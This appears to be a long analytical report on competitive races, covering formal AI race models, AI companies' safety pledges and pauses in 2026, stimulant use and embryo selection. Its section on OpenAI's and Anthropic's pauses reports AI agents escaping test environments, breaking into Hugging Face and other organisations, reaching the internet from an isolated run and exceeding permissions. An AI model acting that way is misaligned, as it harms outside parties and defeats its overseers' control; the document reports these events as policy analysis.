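Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the argument about AI into a mathematical model in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

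A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is small, a team can overtake almost any rival by dropping its precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Reducing safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than letting a rival win. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now bears an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

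s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, this gives a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams the chance rises to 80%, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the chance from 50% to zero, because teams that are less opposed to a rival's success have less reason to take risks.

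Information has a more surprising effect. The formulas in the paper give these results for two teams:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

*Chance of disaster*

In the model, when every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. At the highest enmity, a team that is ahead by 0.3 can't raise its safety level above 0.3 without being overtaken, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. A team with a lead of 1 or more can take every precaution. The race is safer when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because no team then knows that it is weak or that the race is close.

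The last row shows that, at lower enmity, two teams are safer knowing each other's capabilities than knowing only their own. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) modelled races between states and similarly found that public information is usually safer than private information, except when a small lead almost guarantees victory. A law that makes developers publish what their models can do could therefore make an uneven race safer but a very close one more dangerous.

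Some experimental evidence suggests that competitors take risks in response to each other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster. They chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and also reacted to their opponent's choice in the previous round. The players faced lower stakes than a company or government does, but their behaviour suggests that the problem is more than a general taste for risk.

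### When safety research backfires

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that safety research can increase the danger from a technology by encouraging competing states to deploy it earlier.

In one model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. At any point, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides. A state that waits long enough learns to deploy the technology without risk, but its rival may win first.

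In one example, enmity between two states is low and one of them is in the lead. When the most powerful version carries a risk of less than about 17% each time a state uses it, both states deploy it immediately. Between 17% and 20%, the weaker state holds back. Above 20%, the leader can wait as well, and if the other state catches up, both use the safer version.

In this example, if researchers reduce the risk of the powerful version from 25% to 15%, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 16%, because both states now use a version they had previously avoided. Even if they reduced the risk to 5%, the chance of disaster would be about 5%, still slightly higher than before they started.

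The same thing can happen with drugs. If the drug in the university example did its user 4 units of harm, neither student would take it, and each could expect 5 units. If it did only 1 unit of harm, both would take it, and each could expect 4. Efforts to make enhancement safer can therefore leave users worse off, unless the drug brings enough benefits beyond the competition.

Stafford and his co-authors do not conclude that safety research is a bad idea. When enmity is high, states may already be willing to deploy their most powerful version, so making it safer reduces the danger. They suggest that researchers could sometimes wait to share their results until they have a large improvement, or work on a less powerful version that states could use instead. In their model, reducing enmity never increases the risk.

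High enmity may also lead a state that is slightly behind to gamble on a technology it barely understands. A state that has drawn level can be more careful, and one that is hopelessly far behind tends to give up. A modest lead may therefore be worse than no lead, which complicates the common advice that a country should stay ahead so that it has time for safety.

### If second place is worth something

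These models assume that one competitor gets the prize and everyone else loses. That assumption fits competition for a single university place well but the AI market less well, because the company with the second-best model can still sell it.

The assumption is also uncertain for states. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it produced a very sudden leap in capability and could overcome nuclear deterrence. If progress were gradual, other states could keep up or intervene. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works and found that scholars tend not to regard AI competition as a whole as an arms race, mainly because AI has many uses besides weapons.

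Competition can even reward caution. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that liability and the value of reliable systems can change the result of a race. For example, a hospital may pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes. But customers mostly pay for safety that benefits them, and a hospital has little commercial reason to pay extra for a model less likely to help someone attack a power station in another country.

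### If rivals can make a deal

The models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Stafford and colleagues also leave out enforceable agreements. Armstrong and colleagues recognise that teams could merge, or agree to take more care than they would at equilibrium. In their simplest case, merging five teams into two would cut the chance of disaster from 80% to 50%, though competition authorities might object to the mergers.

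An agreement can sometimes work without a court or a world government. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact in which the weaker state gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can enforce itself, because a state that cheats risks losing what the other provides. But when the rewards for being first are high, the pact works only for some sizes of the gap between the two states.

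Governments can also pay developers to be careful instead of punishing them for being reckless. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) recommends rewards when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, which is the early stage of the Collingridge dilemma. A penalty for moving fast at that stage could suppress useful work on something that turns out to be harmless. In the university example, a reward of more than 2 units for abstaining would have the same effect as a penalty of more than 2 for taking the drug, provided the university could tell who had abstained.

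### If the winner loses too

People race only if they believe winning is better than not racing. In Armstrong's model, the winner loses everything in a disaster, but when enmity is at its highest, a team also loses everything if a rival succeeds, so a team that expects to lose everything anyway has no reason to be careful.

Katzke and Futerman reject this view for superintelligence. They think a race to build it could provoke a war before anyone succeeded, since a nuclear-armed rival might attack data centres to avoid permanent defeat. The winner might lose control of a system stronger than its army. Even a system that obeyed its owners would give a few people enough power to overthrow a democracy. They argue that these dangers follow from the racers' belief that superintelligence would be militarily decisive.

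They call the result a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, such as the university example, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs like these:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States holds back | 10 | 0 |
| The United States races | 2 | 1 |

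*Value to the United States*

(Their printed table has the 2 and the 0 the other way round, which contradicts their explanation.) If p is the chance that China holds back, the United States should do the same when

10p > 2p + (1 − p),

that is, when p is greater than 1/9, or about 11%. Inspectors would not have to be perfect to provide that much confidence.

The 11% figure depends on valuing mutual restraint at 10, a number Katzke and Futerman chose as an illustration. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, each side would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back. If it were worth less than 2, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma again.

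*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make AI companies more likely to cooperate, and each corresponds to part of this calculation. The conditions are that companies trust each other (which raises p), gain a lot if both cooperate (the 10), lose little if only the other side cheats (the 0), gain little by cheating alone (the 2) and do badly if everyone cheats (the 1). A regulator could try to change any of these conditions, so it need not rely on fines alone.

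Countries may race to build a technology even when winning is dangerous for the winner. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building it to 5% would make stopping the better choice.

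These calculations depend on what leaders believe. An American president who thought loss of control was impossible might value winning alone at 12 instead of 2, and would then race even if China were certain to hold back. China would have to expect this, so it would race too, however seriously it took the danger. Restraint works in this model only if both governments believe that racing is dangerous and each is reasonably confident that the other believes it.

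*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that an actor who has to choose between losing the race and risking everyone's death might take the risk. Armstrong's model only covers leaders who consider a rival's victory at most as bad as a disaster, and Stafford's assumes that disaster is always worse. Neither model covers a leader who would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory. Better evidence of the danger would not persuade such a leader to stop, so other countries would have to keep the necessary chips out of reach.

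## What rivalry has done to rules on AI

Competition can lead an AI company to drop a safety promise if keeping it would let a rival get ahead. Anthropic dropped one in February 2026, before any rival had got ahead because of it. But competition does not seem to defeat every rule, because later that year both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their own training while competitors carried on.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

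Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out the safeguards a model would need if it gained particular dangerous abilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

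At first, competition helped safety policies spread. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly similar to its own within months, and that these helped inform laws in California, New York and the EU. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a "race to the top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice.

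Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 24 February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" because of a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

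An appendix keeps part of the old pledge, mainly for "highly capable" models, which Anthropic roughly defines as ones that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic is clearly ahead in building such a model, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will match them, and delay until it can. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but might not delay.

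Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it is in a close race with even one careless rival. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, being careful puts the leader at the greatest risk of losing when the race is close.

Anthropic had other reasons for the change besides competition. It had found its danger thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong case that they were safe, but the results did not prove they were dangerous. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in. The company also believed it could not meet the strictest security requirements without government help. It told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

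The change affected promises about future models more than current practice. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, notes that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

Even so, Anthropic lost some trust over the change. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled hearing from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some observers concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. This distrust affects the race because a company that doubts its rivals' promises has less reason to keep its own.

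### Other companies' promises

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying it "may adjust" its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

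OpenAI's clause requires a rival to act first, whereas Anthropic may stop delaying once it believes it has lost its lead. But if several companies adopt clauses like OpenAI's, one careless release gives all the others grounds to relax their own rules.

The voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 are weaker evidence about the effects of rivalry. Wang and colleagues scored the companies' disclosures item by item and gave 11 of the 16 companies zero for protecting models from theft. OpenAI came first overall, whereas the companies in the closest race should have done worst if competition explained such low scores. Large companies may score higher because they publish more.

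### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked the company's slowdown to that incident and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

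OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful actions) for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its "Path to Astra" (September 2026). Meanwhile, it moved resources into safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). Preparations to release Astra continued, and the first customers began getting access on 3 September.

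A second pause followed on 20 September, when an agent reached an outside chatbot from a training run that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had its own agents look for ways out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. The company fixed these and decided to train frontier models without internet access until it had adequate safeguards, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

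OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it had permission to do, Reuters reported in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (September 2026). Shelving it was potentially a greater sacrifice than an 11-day pause, because OpenAI had already paid to develop the model. The company kept selling earlier models and had released GPT-6.2 by December.

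OpenAI's sales then stalled. Its annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). People familiar with the matter largely blamed the weak reception of GPT-6.2. GPT-6.1 might have sold better, or caused another break-in and driven customers away.

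### Amodei's plan and its reception

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was his fear that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

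He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Researchers could learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, employee-like access so they could check how it trains models and whether it keeps its promises. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, with government help where competition law prevented them from cooperating. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

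Anthropic committed itself to the first step of the three-step plan in its CEO's essay, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This step is the most likely to affect a race, since a company has less reason to break its promise when it can see a rival keeping its own. Elon Musk endorsed the essay but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

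Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in "Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns" (September 2026). His example suggests that a company can delay a product without an agreement. It does not show that every company would, or that Meta would if the delay threatened its position.

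By November Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the companies have not given the evaluators the full access they promised, because they also want to protect their intellectual property. If he is right, competition has weakened a measure meant to help competitors trust each other.

### Anthropic's delays

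Anthropic had already held back some work before the essay. In July 2026 it admitted that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. "Improving our alignment and security efforts" (August 2026) reports that the company stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, but did not pause all training.

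Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. In October its chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that the delay had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches.

In November, Anthropic also delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from that month to January. Pretraining is the expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory.

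UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of Anthropic engineers moved from improving models' capabilities to working on safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow. Smaller internal research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time. The company also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it could detect misuse better, but it had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

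Amodei thinks the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose nearly half its lead in a six-week delay. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post hostile to Amodei's proposals.

Anthropic also adopted a shorter wait for every new model that advances the frontier. For 14 days after training such a model, the company may use it for safety work but not for research on making later models more capable. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this wholly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once AI can fully improve itself, in which case the waits would total 84 days. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to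 90 days per model, or 360 to 540 days over six generations, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait.

### Why the companies held back

The best explanation for OpenAI's training pauses is that the company lost control of its agents. Each pause followed an escape by those agents, and the second ended after the company repaired the weaknesses it found. A company with no competitors would also have reason to stop training agents that might attack outsiders. So these pauses show that rivalry does not force a company to ignore immediate danger to itself. They are weaker evidence of whether a company would accept a loss mainly to protect other people.

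Fear of liability is a plausible motive but harder to show. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, and any that suffered damage could sue. Anthropic had a related legal interest because it was about to sell shares to the public and had to disclose risks to investors.

Altman came closer to citing public pressure. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he accepted that putting more effort into safety would have a downside, but thought it was worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly. In a September poll reported by AP, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

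There is less evidence that the companies paused because they expected rivals to follow. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators, a relatively small commitment. Within hours of the November delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence could surpass people, but they did not respond with a delay of their own.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made a more specific proposal on 22 November, that developers agree on a common ceiling for AI capability and not exceed it until they could monitor models better. One possible measure of capability is a model's "loss", or its error in predicting the next piece of text. On OpenAI's test, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know which.

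Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) identifies two obstacles to basing a rule on pretraining loss. Companies test on different data, and later training can make a model more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, therefore favours combining several measures. He announced no agreement with other companies.

Anthropic's November delay is the hardest of these decisions to explain by competition, since no incident forced it and no rival had agreed to do the same. But the company could afford the delay, because it had raised about $81 billion in its share offering eleven days before Amodei announced it and had new models to sell. Better security also protects Anthropic's own property from theft. Tech Trenches reports that the shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though index funds also had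 to buy them that day.

Amodei (2026) does not expect voluntary restraint to be enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls for legislation on risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improvement and the overall pace of development. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

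### Washington and Beijing

The US government has refused to slow its developers down. Trump vowed in late September never to "stifle" AI, and the safety accord he signed with the companies that month is voluntary. Chinese officials had no enthusiasm for Amodei's plan either. Alberto Romero writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state-run Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's development and preserve American dominance.

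The Chinese objection is partly a response to Amodei's proposal. He wants a slowdown that preserves the American lead, with tighter restrictions on the chips and chipmaking equipment China can buy, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. Those restrictions might make an American pause safer for the United States, but they give China little reason to join it.

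The United States and China agreed to talk about AI after Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026. The United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, Axios reported in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions" (September 2026). China called the talks simply an AI dialogue. Reporting incidents could stop either side from mistaking an unintended attack by an AI system for a deliberate one, but it does not commit either side to slowing AI development.

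In December 2025 the American administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, which fits poorly with the idea that Washington will do anything to win. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

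An H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If all the approved chips were that fast and worked together at 40% of full speed, they could carry out the 10²⁶ operations in the FRONTIER Act's threshold in

10²⁶ / (880,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 284,000 seconds,

or a little over three days. A government that considered second place a catastrophe would have little reason to offer its rival that much computing power. Supporters of the sales might answer that they would keep China dependent on American technology, but Nvidia had also lobbied for them for months.

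The policy has since become stricter. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later it added seven companies to a trade blacklist, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Members of both parties want the annual defence bill to go further. Under one proposal, Chinese customers could never again buy the most advanced chips or rent them remotely.

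These restrictions are meant to slow the other side, though they are also a kind of restraint, because American companies give up sales. Neither government has asked its own frontier developers to stop while the other country's developers continue.

### A pause that costs something

The clearest test of the competition argument would be a company or state that held back, suffered a lasting loss because a rival went ahead, and still kept holding back. None of the decisions in 2026 meets that standard. OpenAI's training pauses were short, and its weak sales have another likely explanation. Anthropic may have lost part of its lead by holding back Mythos, but investors still put a record sum into the company.

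Anthropic's next decision could provide better evidence. If Google took many of its customers in early 2027 and Anthropic still extended the delay because its safety work was unfinished, it would be harder to argue that competition keeps any company from following a costly rule. If Anthropic started training early to catch up, that argument would be stronger. Outsiders would need a way to check the dates. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, although Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share-offering documents, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Embedded evaluators with enough access could confirm when training began and whether the safety work was finished.

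A comparable test for states would be whether a government that stopped its own developers from training a more powerful model kept that restriction after a rival government's developers trained one.

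## What rivalry has done to rules on enhancement

Rivalry puts pressure on a rule only if breaking it brings an advantage. A more capable AI model can be worth billions of dollars to its developer. The enhancements available to healthy people today offer far less, and stimulants may not help at all with some difficult work.

### What stimulants do for healthy people

*Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) tested methylphenidate, modafinil and dextroamphetamine, the main ingredient of Adderall, on 40 adults aged 18 to 35. Each person took each drug once and a placebo once, in sessions at least a week apart, and nobody knew who had taken what until the trial was over. In each session, participants tried to fill an imaginary knapsack with the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. The problem is hard because every extra item doubles the number of possible sets.

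The stimulants made people try harder. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones after a placebo, and they moved about six more items in or out of the knapsack per attempt. But they found the best solution about half the time with or without a drug. On the drugs, each move added less value, and the knapsacks they packed were worth slightly less. People whose moves were more productive than average after a placebo tended to fall below average on a drug, apparently because they began with a more random choice of items.

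If exams worked like this, a strong student would have good reason to refuse the drug whatever rivals did, and there would be no collective action problem. But students act on what they believe about a drug, and a student who works longer and harder after taking it may feel sure that it is helping.

The trial tested single doses, at the high end of what doctors prescribe, on one kind of puzzle. Revising for an exam depends more on memory. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* cites a meta-analysis of methylphenidate trials that found some benefit for memory but no significant improvement in attention or planning. *The impact of neuroscience on society* reports that amphetamine and methylphenidate help healthy people learn, mainly when researchers test them after a delay, which is roughly the situation of a student who revises in May for an exam in June.

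Time limits can also affect whether a drug improves performance. In a 2017 trial by Andreas Franke and colleagues, 39 chess players took modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine or a placebo before playing short games against a computer. All three drugs made players think for longer, so they lost more games by running out of time and did no better overall than on the placebo. When the researchers excluded those games, players did better on modafinil and methylphenidate than on the placebo.

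### How much embryo selection can add

The expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring embryo instead of an average one is

G = e(n) × σ,

where e(n) is the expected highest value among n random draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and σ is the standard deviation of the polygenic score among siblings.

IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the population. About half of the variance is between children of the same parents, so the standard deviation among siblings is 15/√2, or 10.6 points. If a score explains 19% of the variance among siblings, its standard deviation is √0.19 × 10.6, or about 4.6 points. The highest-scoring of ten embryos is expected to be 1.54 standard deviations above their average, so the expected gain from choosing it is about 7 points.

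The 19% figure comes from Nucleus Genomics, which released a new intelligence score in September 2026 and advertised a difference of 14 IQ points. According to Freedom Bunker, the company's whitepaper gives 14.3 points as the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026) reports that the company's online calculator uses the same comparison. But parents who skipped the test would get an average embryo, not the lowest-scoring one, and the whitepaper puts the gain over an average embryo at half the gap, about 7 points.

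The best-known earlier estimate is much lower. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) simulated selecting embryos by a score that explained 4.3% of the variance in cognitive ability among young Greek men, and found an average gain of about 3 points from ten embryos. The often-quoted figure of 2.5 points is for five embryos, a typical number for one IVF cycle.

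| Embryos | e(n) | Gain if the score explains 4.3% | Gain if the score explains 19% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.4 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.5 | 11.6 |

*Expected gain in IQ points over an average embryo, from the formula*

A better score therefore helps much more than extra embryos. In a Carmi Lab Q&A about the 2019 paper, the researchers predicted that IQ gains would grow substantially as genetic studies got larger, and Nucleus's figures suggest they were right.

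Those figures need independent confirmation. Nucleus tested its score on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Testing siblings was the right choice, because scores usually predict differences within families less well than differences between strangers. But the "IQ" measure was a short test of verbal and numerical reasoning, and the company adjusted its result upwards to allow for the test's imprecision. If the test's reliability were 0.6, for example, an adjusted figure of 19% would mean that the score explained only about 11% of the variance in siblings' actual results (0.19 × 0.6). Scores also predict less well for people of other ancestries. A couple who gave equal weight to IQ and an unrelated trait when selecting would gain about 5 IQ points instead of 7 (7.1/√2).

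*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a more sceptical post on the genetics blog The Infinitesimal, reports a simulated gain of 6 IQ points from ten embryos, fairly close to the company's figure. It also reports that when one person takes an IQ test twice within 30 days, the two scores differ by 8 points on average.

A week before the new score came out, the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's watchdog, recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it can accurately tell which embryo will be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. The objection and the 7-point gain can both be right. By the company's own figures, the highest-scoring of ten embryos would grow up to be the smartest of the ten only about a quarter of the time, compared with a tenth if parents chose at random.

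Karavani and colleagues studied 28 large families and found that the child with the highest genetic score for height became the tallest adult in only about a quarter of them.

With an average gain of 7 points, a child's chance of outscoring a child from another family would rise from 50% to about 63%. The hypothetical drug in the university example raised it to 80%. One Nucleus customer told CBS News she had spent about $10,000 on screening, though she said her main aim was a healthy baby.

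### How many people use stimulants

In a 2005 American survey of nearly 11,000 randomly chosen students at 119 colleges, 4.1% had misused a prescription stimulant in the past year. The rate ranged from zero to 25% across colleges and was higher where admission was more competitive, which fits the idea that rivalry encourages use. But users also tended to have lower grades and to belong to fraternities or sororities, so some may have been catching up on missed work or taking the drugs at parties.

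British figures are less reliable. *Focus on Cognitive Enhancement* cites a 2016 survey by an Oxford student newspaper in which 15.6% of students said they had knowingly taken stimulants without a prescription. Students who use stimulants may have been more willing to answer. The review also reports that online shipments of modafinil to Oxford, Cambridge and two London universities may double at exam time. This suggests that students take the drug to study, but not that they feel forced to.

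People may also hide their drug use, especially if they could lose a licence. Franke and colleagues surveyed surgeons at five conferences in 2011 and got 1,105 usable replies, from little more than a third of those they approached. When they asked directly, 8.9% admitted having used a prescription or illegal drug to improve their mental performance. They estimated 19.9% using a method called randomised response.

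In randomised response, chance decides whether each person answers the sensitive question or a harmless one, and the researchers never learn which. If a share p answers the sensitive question, and a share y would say yes to the harmless one, the overall share of yes answers is

λ = pπ + (1 − p)y,

where π is the share who have used the drugs. The researchers know p and y, so they can solve for π. Suppose three-quarters of people get the drug question, half would say yes to the harmless question, and 27.5% say yes overall. Then π = (0.275 − 0.125)/0.75, or 20%.

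Surgeons who reported more pressure to perform at work were also more likely to report drug use. This is some of the most direct evidence that people feel pressured, but the pressure could come from long hours or fear of mistakes as well as from rivals.

The Global Drug Survey, an online questionnaire, found that the share of respondents in 15 countries who had used stimulants or modafinil for enhancement in the past year rose from about 5% in 2015 to 14% in 2017. However, its respondents choose to take part and are often interested in drugs. The US government's household survey, which uses a random sample, found that about 2% of Americans aged 12 or over had misused prescription stimulants in both years. Its figure for 2023 was 1.4%, though its methods had changed by then. The two surveys cover different drugs and age groups, but the household survey shows no sign of use tripling in the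 United States.

Few universities have tested whether a rule of their own would help. In 2011, Duke University began treating the unauthorised use of prescription drugs to improve academic performance as cheating. Sports bodies ban the same drugs and test athletes for them, but universities do not test students.

### What parents would choose

In *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits*, Awad, Colombatto and colleagues studied separately whether people want genetic information about embryos and what they do once they have it. Earlier surveys had combined these questions. They asked 735 American adults whether they would test embryos for four attributes. Another 732 saw the genetic risks of pairs of hypothetical embryos and chose one embryo from each pair.

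| Attribute | Would test for it | Fall in the chance of choosing an embryo at higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 79% | 40 points |
| Low IQ | 65% | 32 points |
| Antisocial behaviour | 58% | 36 points |
| Vision impairment | 55% | 19 points |

Respondents were generally keener to test for heart disease and vision impairment than for low IQ and antisocial behaviour. But when they had the information, they avoided a higher risk of low IQ more strongly than a higher risk of vision impairment. A study of 623 adults in China found a similar pattern with slightly larger effects. A journal had accepted the design before the researchers collected their data, so they could not change their hypotheses to fit the results.

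The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *People say they would not want to test embryos* (2026) cautions that the choices were hypothetical and that the scenarios made behavioural predictions look more reliable than they are. The researchers also asked about avoiding low IQ, which probably attracts more support than selecting for high IQ. A parent might avoid low IQ for the child's own sake, without thinking about other people's children.

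An American survey published in *Science* in 2023 came closer to measuring competition. According to PET, a British fertility and genetics charity, 43% of respondents would be happy to screen embryos for intelligence, and a third would be likely to edit an embryo's genes to improve the child's chances of getting into university. A place at a selective university is a positional good, so many people seem willing in principle to use genetics to compete for one.

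### The British data route

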